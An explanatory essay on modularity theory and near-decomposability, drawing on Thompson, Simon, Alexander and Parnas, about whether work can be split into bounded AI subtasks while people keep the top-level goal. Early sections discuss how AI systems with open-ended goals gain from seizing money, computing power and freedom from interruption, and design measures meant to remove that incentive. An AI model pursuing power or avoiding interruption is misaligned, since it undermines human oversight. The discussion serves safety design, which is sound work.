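# How far work can be split into bounded AI subtasks: near-decomposability and modularity theory

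## What it means to split work and keep the goal

Modularity theory is the study of when a complex whole divides into parts that different people can make, change or repair separately. It developed in economics, software engineering and the study of organisations from the 1960s onwards. Its central question is how much two people working on different pieces of a job need to know about what the other is doing. This matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals for using powerful AI systems safely depend on dividing work in a particular way.

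Under these proposals, people keep the *top-level goal*, the open-ended aim that all the work serves, such as curing a disease or running a profitable shop. AI systems receive only *bounded subtasks*, which have a stated input, a stated output and a stopping point, and which a worker can do without knowing the wider purpose. Translating four pages into Spanish is a bounded subtask, but making a company succeed in Spain is not, because no amount of effort finishes it and almost anything might help.

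### Why a stopping point might make an AI system safer

The entry *Task (AI goal)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible fails this test, because more effort always produces more paperclips. An instruction that sounds modest can also give a system a goal that fails the test. In Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps adding water until it floods the workshop.

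Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. A task-based AGI would follow a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Eric Drexler's AI services are much like task-based AGI. GreaterWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes them as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

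The main attraction of bounded tasks is that they give a system little to gain from extra power. A system whose goal has no upper limit can always benefit from more money, more computing power and more freedom from interruption. A system that has to translate four pages needs a dictionary and a few minutes, and once it has finished, nothing it could seize would improve the result much. A designer can further reduce the incentive to seek power by ensuring that the system cannot affect the outside world until a session ends, and that the operator has already given out all the reward for that session by then. Influence over the outside world then cannot raise the reward, however capable the system is.

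Separate orders also let the user step in. The system can ask questions before and during the job, though the *Task AGI* entry adds that it must recognise when a situation is ambiguous. If the system can finish each task "once and for all", as GreaterWrong's *Task AGI open problems* puts it, the user has a natural point to check the result before giving the next order.

These reasons have limits, because a stopping point weakens the incentive to pursue wider aims but does not remove it. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, grants that activities of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. But gaining ability is useful for almost any goal, including small ones, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to gain it wherever that tendency arose. Keeping a system weak in one field is also harder than it looks, because the system can often derive the missing ability from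 more general ones. The argument also requires that the system really have the small task as its goal, and writing a short order does not ensure that.

### Can the pieces be done, done apart, and put together again?

Suppose that bounded subtasks are as safe as their advocates hope. The plan still works only if valuable work comes in such pieces, and discussions of that point often run three questions together:

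- Can an AI system do each piece?
- Can different workers do the pieces apart, without consulting one another?
- Can someone put the results together again so that they serve the top-level goal?

A yes to the first question does not answer the other two. In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) gave ten office tasks to groups of AI agents (an *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task). Ju ran each task ten times with each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). In one condition, each agent saw only the description of its own subtask, and Ju joined the outputs without review. In the other, an orchestrator planned the assignments, passed intermediate results between agents and reconciled conflicts.

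When the agents worked separately, they did well on six of the tasks, including writing feature specifications and carrying out a security audit. Most of those scores were 100%, and the lowest was 60%, for Haiku on ticket escalation. The other four tasks required the agents to share a limited resource: a budget, a headcount, or the capacity of a production line or of a software team's next work period. All three models scored 0% on these tasks. The orchestrator recovered much of the loss but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

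An agent can write a sensible budget for one department and still break the constraint on the total because it cannot see what the other agents have claimed, so those zeros don't measure the models' skill. The models date from 2025, but more capable ones would lack the same information. Ju's experiment clearly distinguishes a model's ability from whether the task can be split, but it is small and he chose the tasks to illustrate a theory, so it gives no estimate of how common such failures are in real offices.

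Ju's orchestrator also raises a difficulty for the safety proposal, because it was part of the AI system and had access to the whole job. If people are to keep the top-level goal, a person has to do the planning and reconciling, or at least control it. An AI system that takes over that role no longer has a small task.

*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) draws a related distinction, treating joint work by people and AI as a problem of organisation design. Performance depends both on whether agents do different kinds of task and on how strongly, and in what order, their decisions affect one another.

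### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

*Interdependence* is the degree to which the right way to do one task depends on how someone does another. The standard vocabulary comes from *Organizations in Action* (1967), in which the American sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence.

Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, define *pooled* interdependence by the absence of work flow between units. Each unit uses its own inputs and makes its own contribution to the whole. For example, ten volunteers might each pick one row of an orchard, and the harvest is everything they pick.

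In *sequential* interdependence, work passes one way, as when one person washes the dishes and another dries them. The drier cannot start without a washed plate, but the washer never needs to hear from the drier.

In *reciprocal* interdependence, each worker's output returns as a new input after someone else has changed it. A lyricist and a composer work like this. The melody might need a line with two fewer syllables, and the shorter line might then suggest a different rhythm, so neither could have finished first.

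The three kinds call for different ways of coordinating. Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, list Thompson's methods as standardisation, plan and mutual adjustment. The fruit pickers need a common rule about ripeness, the dishwashers need an order of work, and the songwriters have to keep talking to each other. Mutual adjustment takes the most effort and is the least compatible with handing out self-contained instructions.

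Designers of AI systems have already adopted the easier part of this scheme. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) presents ORCH, a system for organising agents that implements pooled and sequential interdependence. In pooled work, drones can search different regions of a map, or bulldozers can take different targets in a tree-cutting mission. In sequential work, where one step needs the output of another, a "vertical manager" handles the sequence. Even in pooled work, whoever is in charge must divide the objective, prevent duplication and combine the results.

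Thompson's categories don't fully determine whether workers can do the pieces separately. Ju applies the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which states that separate computers working on one problem can reach a correct answer without coordinating if and only if the problem is *monotonic*. In a monotonic problem, new information never overturns an earlier valid conclusion. Some reciprocal work is monotonic. For example, two birdwatchers adding sightings to a shared list may each be prompted by the other's entries, but they never have to remove one. Some sequential work isn't, because a reviewer who can send a draft back for rewriting makes the writer's output provisional. The theorem covers only correctness, so workers on a monotonic task may still go faster, or produce a more consistent style, if they talk.

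Victor and Blackburn had an older complaint, that Thompson's scale ranks interdependence without measuring it. They repeat a question from two earlier critics, McCann and Galbraith: do three pooled interdependencies amount to more or less than one reciprocal one? Their own proposal is a score from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely dependent). For two units A and B, the score for A is

$$\text{A's dependence} = \frac{FC^2 + BC^2}{RC^2 + BC^2 + FC^2}$$

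*RC* is how much A's own action changes A's results, *FC* is how much B's action changes them regardless of what A does, and *BC* is how much they depend on whether the two actions fit together.

Victor and Blackburn's example is an order from a customer with unknown credit. The sales manager earns commission on volume, so only the credit manager's approval matters to the sales manager, and it is worth 5 in every case. The sales manager's dependence is 25/25, or 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a risky order and gains 2 when the two decisions agree, which gives a dependence of 4/(16 + 4), or 0.2. (They print 0.33, which is the ratio without squaring.) The sales manager depends completely on the credit manager, who depends only slightly on the sales manager, so a map of the links in a piece of work has to record their direction.

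### A dependency matrix for a conference

A *dependency matrix*, which engineers call a design structure matrix, does this. It is a square table with the same tasks down the side and along the top. In the version below, a cross means that the task in the row needs information from the task in the column. The six tasks are for an imaginary conference, listed in the order an organiser might have jotted them down.

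| Needs information from: | Badges | Venue | Catering | Ticket price | Date | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Badges** | – | X | | | X | |
| **Venue** | | – | | X | X | X |
| **Catering** | | X | – | | X | X |
| **Ticket price** | | X | | – | X | X |
| **Date** | | X | | X | – | X |
| **Budget** | | X | | X | X | – |

If the organiser works down the list, a cross to the right of the diagonal marks a task that needs an answer nobody has produced yet, so the organiser must guess and may have to redo the work later. Ten of the 17 crosses lie on that side. Reordering the rows, and the columns to match, makes the structure clearer without changing any dependencies.

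| Needs information from: | Venue | Date | Budget | Ticket price | Catering | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Venue** | – | X | X | X | | |
| **Date** | X | – | X | X | | |
| **Budget** | X | X | – | X | | |
| **Ticket price** | X | X | X | – | | |
| **Catering** | X | X | X | | – | |
| **Badges** | X | X | | | | – |

Only six crosses now lie to the right of the diagonal, all among the first four tasks. No ordering can leave fewer, because each of those four tasks depends on the other three. The venue is free only on certain dates, the date changes the hire charge, the charge affects the budget, and the budget limits the ticket price. The price affects how many people come, and so how large a venue the organiser needs. These four tasks form a block with reciprocal interdependence.

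Catering and badge printing use decisions made in other tasks but don't affect those decisions. Once the block is settled, the organiser can ask a caterer to provide lunch for 200 people at a set address, on a set day and within a set budget. This is a bounded subtask because the caterer doesn't need to know what the conference is for. Somebody else can print the badges at the same time, because neither job has a cross in the other's row, which means neither depends on the other. In Thompson's terms, both jobs have a sequential dependence on the block and a pooled interdependence with each other.

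The block, by contrast, can go to one worker or a small group in constant contact, but it cannot be split among four workers who do not talk. Settling it also means choosing between, say, a large cheap event and a small expensive one, which nobody can do well without knowing why the conference is happening. The person who holds the top-level goal therefore has to stay involved in this part of the work.

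Thompson expected organisations to arrive at this arrangement. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) transcribes his claim that organisations group positions to minimise coordination costs. In his account, they first put reciprocally interdependent positions together in a local group with some autonomy. If there are none, they group sequentially interdependent positions, and if there are none of those either, they group similar positions so that common rules can cover them.

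This result depends on the allowance the organiser set. If every caterer costs more than the allowance, the organiser must reopen the budget, a cross appears in the budget row, and catering joins the block. Catering stays out of the block if the allowance is firm and the organiser knows it is sufficient. Ju found the same sensitivity to assumptions when he reclassified ten business tasks under other reasonable assumptions about timing, shared resources and review. Seven kept their status, and three switched between needing coordination and not needing it.

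### Counting the possible links

A job split into *n* tasks has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between tasks, one for each pair. Six tasks have 15 possible links, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950, so going from ten tasks to a hundred multiplies the possible links by 110. If most of those links mattered, dividing large jobs would be impractical.

In modular work, most pairs of tasks have no link. A *module* is a group of tasks with close ties to one another and loose ties to everything else. Suppose a hundred tasks fall into 25 modules of four, each as closely linked as the conference block. Each module contains six pairs, so 150 pairs, or about 3% of the total, fall within modules. The other 4,800 pairs span two modules, and the work divides well if nearly all of them have no link or, in the economist Herbert Simon's version, only a weak one. The conference is less modular, since 11 of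 its 15 pairs have a link. It still contains two jobs that can be handed out, because five of the 11 links run one way.

Whoever divides the work has to know which subtasks don't depend on each other. In *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) describe the classic procedure, in which managers split the work into subtasks, grouped the most interdependent ones into jobs and left the weaker links to run between jobs. This required managers to understand the work before anyone began it. They argue that in many present-day organisations, demands shift and people discover parts of the task while doing it, so nobody can identify all the dependencies at the start.

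## Near-decomposability: when parts can be treated separately

Counting links treats weak and strong connections alike. Most jobs contain many weak connections, and whoever divides the work needs to know which ones the workers can ignore, and for how long. Simon (1962) gave the classic answer in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He observed that complex systems are often hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems made up of smaller subsystems, whether or not any part gives orders to another. A book with chapters, sections and paragraphs is a hierarchy in this sense, and so is a body with organs, tissues and cells. Simon wanted to explain why such systems are common and how they behave.

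### The two watchmakers

To explain why they are common, Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers phone often, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the group he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

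Simon assumed a 1% chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete only one. But Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call only about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Simon also estimated that Tempus loses an average of 100 parts' work to each call and Hora loses five, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the three ratios (1/111, 20 and 20,000), he concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

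The exact ratio is about half that. If *p* is the chance of a call at each placement, the expected number of placements needed to get *n* parts in a row is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

For Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million. For Hora, with *n* = 10, it comes to 10.6 for each assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so the ratio is just under 2,000. Simon's figure is too high because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and a finished group takes ten.

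Simon did not take the number seriously himself, and the correction does not change his point. But the formula shows how much the result depends on how often the phone rings. With one call in 1,000 placements, Tempus needs only about 1.5 times as many placements as Hora. If nobody ever calls, Tempus is faster, because he makes 1,000 placements and Hora makes 1,110, including 110 to join groups together. They need the same number at roughly one call in 5,000 placements. Stable groups save work when something is likely to go wrong before the whole is finished.

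Simon was mainly interested in evolution. He argued that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on the number of stable intermediate forms. If groups at the same level can form at the same time, the total time grows only with the number of levels. With groups of ten, 1,000 parts make three levels and a million parts make six.

In delegated work, the equivalent of a stable group is a piece that stays finished when another piece fails. For example, a translated chapter is still finished if the book's layout goes wrong. But Hora starts with a watch already designed in stable groups, so the parable doesn't show how to find such a design.

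### A safe whose dials click

Simon's next example is a search for the combination of a safe. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100<sup>10</sup> possible combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly can expect to test half of them, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, at about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500 tries.

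Both safes can have the same combination, but the click lets a burglar check one dial without knowing the other nine. Ten burglars could therefore take one dial each on the clicking safe and finish sooner. Dividing up the dials wouldn't help with the safe that doesn't click, because no burglar could tell a right setting from a wrong one until all ten dials were right. So a small piece of work is ready to hand out only if someone can recognise a good result without seeing the rest. Simon made the same connection for problem solving, where a partial result that the solver can recognise as progress plays the part of Hora's stable groups.

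Simon thought that the safe example might overstate the saving because it assumes that all combinations are equally likely, and that the watchmaker example understates it because the parts always arrive in the right order. Much office work also gives less reliable signs that a part is right than the safe's clicks do, since a chapter can read well by itself and still contradict the next one.

### Heat in a building

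Simon explained how hierarchies behave by comparing the links inside subsystems with the links between them. In a thin gas, the molecules hardly affect one another, so a physicist can treat each as independent. Simon called such a system decomposable. In a denser gas, the forces between molecules start to matter, and the system becomes *nearly decomposable*, meaning the links between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the links inside them.

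His main illustration is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within any one room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. Several days later, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

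Simon put this into a matrix with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. This is a dependency matrix with strengths in place of crosses. If each room's cubicles are listed together, all the large entries fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε (epsilon).

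He stated two propositions about systems of this kind:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of what the others are doing in the short run.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

In the building, each room first settles at the average of its own cubicles' starting temperatures, almost regardless of the room next door. After that, the cubicles in a room no longer differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

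### The theorem and its conditions

The mathematics came from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a combination of two simpler systems, a set of independent subsystems and an aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. The result, now known as the Simon-Ando theorem, holds in the limit as the entries outside the blocks approach zero.

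A building with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each is enough to see it work. At every step, each cubicle closes 0.2 of the gap between its own temperature and its roommate's, and 0.005 of the gap to each cubicle in the other room. The new temperatures are the old ones multiplied by

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.79&0.2&0.005&0.005\\0.2&0.79&0.005&0.005\\0.005&0.005&0.79&0.2\\0.005&0.005&0.2&0.79\end{pmatrix}$$

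The gap between two roommates shrinks at each step to 1 − 2(0.2) − 2(0.005) = 0.59 of its size, so it halves in 1.3 steps. The gap between the two rooms' averages shrinks at each step to 1 − 4(0.005) = 0.98 of its size, so it takes 34 steps to halve. If the rate between rooms rises from 0.005 to 0.1, the halving times become 0.8 and 1.4 steps, so there is no longer a short run in which each room changes almost independently of the other.

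The temperatures after five steps show what a person would get wrong by studying each room alone.

| Degrees | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Five steps later, if no heat crosses between rooms | 20.8 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Five steps later, rate between rooms 0.005 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Five steps later, rate between rooms 0.1 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 14.5 |

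When the links between rooms are weak, ignoring the other room produces an error of about half a degree. When they are strong, the error is four or five degrees, even though the links between rooms are still only half as strong as those within them. To treat the rooms separately, the links between them have to be much weaker than the links within them.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same two phases for any stochastic matrix of this form. A stochastic matrix has non-negative entries, and each row adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the effect of several steps. After a fairly short time, the rows within each diagonal block become almost identical, so a cubicle's starting temperature affects both cubicles in its room almost equally. Much later, all the rows are almost identical, so it hardly matters which room the heat started in. For the matrix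 above, the entries in the diagonal blocks are all about 0.45 after ten steps, and those outside are about 0.05. After 300 steps, all 16 entries are close to 0.25.

When the links between groups are small but not zero, treating the groups separately gives an approximation. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that its accuracy depends on three things. The first is ε, the maximum degree of coupling between groups. The second is each group's conditioning (roughly, how far a small change in its numbers moves its solution), and the third is its indecomposability (how tightly its members are linked). Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, gives the error as of order ε, so if the groups stay the same inside, halving a small coupling roughly halves the error. Courtois also worked out a procedure for finer estimates, in ε².

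The coupling in this bound is a total, so many weak links can make it large. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, add up the entries outside the block in each row and take the largest sum, which they say is generally below 0.1. Their eight-state example, taken from Courtois, has a coupling of 0.001. The four-cubicle building has a coupling of 0.01 in its weak version and 0.2 in its strong one. A cubicle with 100 outside links of 0.005 each would have a coupling of 0.5, even though each link is as weak as before. Weak links add up in the same way for an office worker who has to settle one small detail with each of 100 colleagues.

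The members of each group must also interact strongly with one another. If the rate between roommates drops from 0.2 to 0.01 while the rate between rooms stays at 0.005, roommates take 23 steps to halve their difference and rooms take 34. The separation between the two timescales has almost gone, although nothing outside the rooms has changed.

The theorem covers linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar results for the long-run behaviour of a nonlinear model of prices. Other nonlinear systems would need their own proofs.

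### From rooms to subtasks

If each room stands for a bounded subtask and each cubicle for a decision inside it, the first proposition means that a worker can settle the decisions in a subtask before other people's choices change the right answers. The second means that the worker only needs to send a summary to whoever holds the top-level goal. The caterer has to report the cost per head and the serving time, but not where the bread comes from.

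The halving times also limit how long a subtask can run without updates. In the weakly linked building, a worker can finish a five-step subtask before the other room has had much effect. Over 50 steps, the rooms close almost two-thirds of the gap between them, so a worker who had heard nothing in that time would be relying on old information. The same division of work can therefore suit short assignments but fail for long ones. A stopping point lets the person in charge pass on what has changed elsewhere, which is useful regardless of whether a system has an incentive to seek power.

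Simon thought organisations already work somewhat like this. He compared the boundaries between departments to the walls between rooms. He also thought that senior executives probably talk to one another less often than junior ones do, but for longer at a time, and he noted a general belief that they plan further ahead. These remarks are plausible, but he offered no measurements for them.

Part of his explanation was that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, and so can have strong ties with only a few others. Software agents that can read hundreds of messages at once need not share this limit, so anyone who wants to limit interaction between them may have to do so deliberately.

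### When a weak link decides the result

The theorem describes quantities that influence one another at fixed rates and settle down over time. Its matrix doesn't record how much a given error matters to the purpose of a task. Suppose someone will collect a medicine from cubicle B2 after five steps, and it spoils above 9.5 degrees. A worker who ignores room A predicts 9.2 degrees and leaves the medicine where it is. The true temperature is 9.8, so the medicine spoils even though the prediction was off by only about half a degree, as expected.

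Ju's budget tasks failed in much the same way, because their parts shared a single total. If success requires every piece to fit, a planner can't assume that a link between pieces is unimportant because it rarely comes up or carries little information.

Summaries cause a related difficulty, since someone has to know in advance which details other people will depend on. A room's average temperature is a good summary because, once the room has settled, only the average affects neighbouring rooms. But two carpenters making a door and its frame in separate workshops may make hundreds of decisions that don't affect each other and still both need the width to the millimetre, which a report that the door is "going well" leaves out.

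Weak links can also determine how a system divides its time in the long run. Suppose a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, has two groups of states. If it crosses between them in either direction with probability 0.001 per step, it spends half its time in each group. If the probability of leaving the first group rises to 0.003, that group's share falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003), or a quarter, even though a change of 0.002 is too small to notice in the short-run behaviour of either group.

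Specialists describe this as a numerical problem. *A Revised Stochastic Complementation Algorithm for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* calls such problems ill-conditioned and notes that many methods of solving them lose accuracy. Barlow, however, finds in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods* that the problems are usually well-conditioned when the theory allows for the chains' structure, although standard theory makes them look very sensitive to small changes. In the example, errors of a few per cent in both crossing probabilities would hardly change the answer, but rounding one of them down to zero would make the system end up permanently in one group.

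*A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains* describes the typical history of a nearly uncoupled system as long periods of fairly constant behaviour, broken by sudden, extreme changes. A manager who watches a divided project for a month might see no sign of a dependency that affects the work once a year.

Simon said that his theories might have relevance in other fields, but that "application would be too strong a term". In *The Architect of Complexity*, the ecologist Simon Levin thinks that the similarities Simon found go well beyond metaphor, though he warns that scientists who cross between disciplines sometimes settle for superficial ones. For the division of work, the comparison with the building works well when influence is gradual and small errors do little harm, but poorly when the pieces have to fit exactly.

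### An almost empty world

Simon believed that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he granted that they are "very special" and make up a tiny share of all conceivable systems, a share that depends on how small ε has to be. In chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another have about 10. In a company, two people in the same department generally interact more than two people in different departments.

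He generalised this as the "empty world hypothesis", which holds that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. A tolerable description of reality therefore needs to include only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. His example was Mother Hubbard, who could say her cupboard was bare without listing everything missing from it. If he is right, someone planning a large job can leave out most of the possible links between tasks.

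Simon supported this with a collection of examples, some of which fit badly. Nylon is a long chain of identical units with no obvious levels, but he counted it as a limiting case of hierarchy. Including such cases protects the general claim from counterexamples but also makes it harder to test. In an economy, consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, so he had to modify his idea of decomposability to accommodate it.

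Simon also saw that his examples might be a biased sample. If there are important systems that are complex without being hierarchic, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He did not settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because the rest eludes them, though the watchmaker argument persuaded him that the first was at least half the truth. He kept all this when he reprinted the essay in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). The book's 1981 edition had changed the essay only to correct blatant errors, update a few facts and add some transitions.

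The same bias affects what a company can learn about its own work. Its job descriptions record the divisions somebody managed to write down and omit any dependency nobody has noticed.

### Alexander's overlapping units

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander criticized the habit of seeing hierarchies everywhere. He was writing about town planning and did not discuss Simon, but the objection applies to both. He called a structure a tree if any two of its units are either wholly separate or one lies wholly inside the other. Units in a semilattice may overlap, and the part that two overlapping units share is also a unit. A tree built on 20 elements can contain at most 19 further subsets, while a semilattice on the same 20 can contain more than 1,000,000.

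Alexander's small example is a street corner in Berkeley, where a drugstore has a newsrack near its entrance. People waiting at the traffic light read the headlines, and some buy a paper. The newsrack belongs both with the drugstore and with the pavement and traffic light. His large example is Middlesbrough, an English city of 200,000 that Ruth Glass's redevelopment plan would have divided into 29 neighbourhoods. Glass drew the boundaries where building types, incomes and jobs changed most sharply. She then looked at where the users of schools, clubs, post offices and grocers lived, and found that these areas overlapped and did not match the neighbourhoods.

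Alexander pointed out that in a tree, a piece of one unit can connect with other units only through its own unit as a whole, as if people could make friends outside the family only when the entire family did. This is close to Simon's second proposition, that subsystems affect one another only in aggregate. Simon allowed direct links between individual members as long as they were weak, but Alexander claimed that in a living city many of them are strong.

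Work is hard to divide when groups of tasks overlap, because any boundary between the groups cuts strong links. Suppose task 3 has strong links to tasks 1 and 2, and equally strong links to tasks 4 and 5. Grouping it with either pair cuts its two links to the other, however the matrix is ordered.

Simon could have answered that Glass drew her groups wrongly. He proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom rather than by who lives near whom, and he noted that telephone wires allow strong links across great distances. Groups drawn this way might overlap less than Glass's neighbourhoods. Alexander would reply that friendships overlap too. He wrote that if a man is asked to name his friends, and they are then asked to name theirs, they will all name different people. He stated this as a general truth about modern society and gave no survey to support it.

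Harary and Rockey (1976) criticised Alexander's mathematics in *A city is not a semilattice either*. They objected that he changed his units between examples, using traffic lights and people in one and whole neighbourhoods in another. They argued that a semilattice is too restrictive to describe even a grid of streets like Manhattan's. They also showed that the routes through Christianopolis, an ideal city that Andreae designed on paper in 1619, form a semilattice, although Alexander associated planned cities with trees. Harary and Rockey agreed with him that a city isn't a tree, but their objections mean that a job's pieces and links have to be defined before anyone can say whether the job is a tree.

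The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Simon that complex systems need hierarchy, but found the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He thought the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He suggested that complex systems may be both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. Fisher's result partly supports Simon, because it shows that nonlinearity does not always destroy the separation, but anyone who relies on it has to show that their own system is of a suitable kind.

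The best answer to the problem of overlap comes from Simon's treatment of consumption, which he gave a special role because it was strongly linked to almost everything. Task 3 can be given a similar role among the five tasks. If someone settles it first and holds it fixed, tasks 1 and 2 no longer have any connection with tasks 4 and 5, and two workers can take one pair each. The conference organiser does this by fixing the budget before calling the caterer. This works well when the shared decisions are few and will stay settled. Whoever makes them has to understand the needs of both sides, and with a hundred such decisions, that person would still be doing most of the work.

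## Information hiding: where to draw the boundaries

Settling a shared decision early and keeping it fixed works until someone has to change it. If the conference organiser cuts the budget a week before the event, the caterer has to replan the lunch. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed drawing boundaries so that such a change affects only one piece of work. In his method, *information hiding*, each module contains a decision that is likely to change, and the people making the other modules work without knowing what was decided.

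### A program that builds a keyword index

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used the example of a program that builds a keyword index, which lets people find a title from any word in it. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles. It makes extra versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. From the titles "Garden Birds" and "Sea Birds", it produces:

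- Birds Garden
- Birds Sea
- Garden Birds
- Sea Birds

A reader who looks under B finds both books, although neither title begins with "Birds". A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, so nobody really needs to divide it. Parnas treated it as a large project because a real one would have been too big to discuss thoroughly.

His first division has one module for each step in the processing:

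1. Input reads the lines and stores them in the computer's memory.
2. Circular shift makes a table showing where each rearranged version starts.
3. Alphabetising puts that table in order.
4. Output prints the index, using the sorted table and the stored lines.
5. Master control runs the other four in turn.

Parnas thought most programmers would divide the job roughly like this. But the steps depend on the same details of how the text is stored in memory. To save space, the input module packs four characters into each unit of memory and marks the end of a word with a character that has no other use. Whoever writes the output module has to know both conventions.

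The second division has six modules. A new line storage module holds the text, and only its author needs to know how. Code in any other module can request the third character of the second word of line 5 without depending on where that character is stored. The circular shifter lets other modules read the rearranged lines as if they were all stored, even if the shifter works out each character on demand. The alphabetiser supplies the first line in sorted order, then the second, and so on, and hides when the sorting takes place. Input, output and master control remain, but they now use these services.

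Parnas defined a module as an assignment of responsibility, so his two divisions are divisions of work. They could produce identical programs once a computer had assembled the parts, but they differ in what each programmer has to know.

### Five likely changes

Parnas listed five decisions that might change later. The table shows which modules a programmer would have to alter for each change.

| Decision that changes | Divided by step | Divided by hidden decision |
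|---|---|---|
| Format of the incoming lines | 1 (input) | 1 (input) |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | 5 (all) | 1 (line storage) |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | 5 (all) | 1 (line storage) |
| Making a table of the rearranged lines instead of storing them in full | 3 (circular shift, alphabetising, output) | 1 (circular shifter) |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | At least 2 (alphabetising, output) | 1 (alphabetiser) |
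| **Total** | **At least 16** | **5** |

Parnas gave no exact count for the last change under the first division, but he noted that the output module requires a finished index. The totals count every alteration equally, although master control would presumably need less work than the other modules because it does little except run them. Parnas also chose the list of changes himself to illustrate his point. His evidence that the second division works in practice was its use in undergraduate class projects. He also considered it easier to understand, but called this a subjective judgement.

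The second division also lets people start work sooner. Under the first, the groups have to design the shared tables together, and those tables strongly affect how efficiently the program runs. Under the second, they mainly have to agree on the names of the services and on what information goes in and out. Somebody must settle these same points before handing over a bounded subtask.

Parnas proposed starting with a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. He thought it was almost always wrong to start with a flowchart, a diagram of the steps in order, because a decision about storage can affect every step.

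Parnas (1971), in an earlier technical report also titled *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that hiding a decision can also let a team postpone it. His example was a translator for programs made up of text-replacement rules. It can be an interpreter, which carries out the rules directly, or a compiler, which first turns them into machine code. Interpreters and compilers are conventionally divided into different modules, so the team has to choose between them before it can divide the work. Parnas instead put how a rule is carried out in one module, and rule storage, the choice of the next rule and text handling in others. Switching between an interpreter and a compiler then mainly affected one module.

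### A boundary is a bet on what will stay fixed

An interface is also a decision, and everyone who uses it depends on it. Drawing a boundary therefore assumes that the interface will change less than whatever lies behind it. Parnas called one of his own interface decisions a design error. He had specified the order in which the circular shifter lists the rearranged lines. Nobody needed that order, and it ruled out a design in which the lines come out already alphabetised, leaving the alphabetiser nothing to do.

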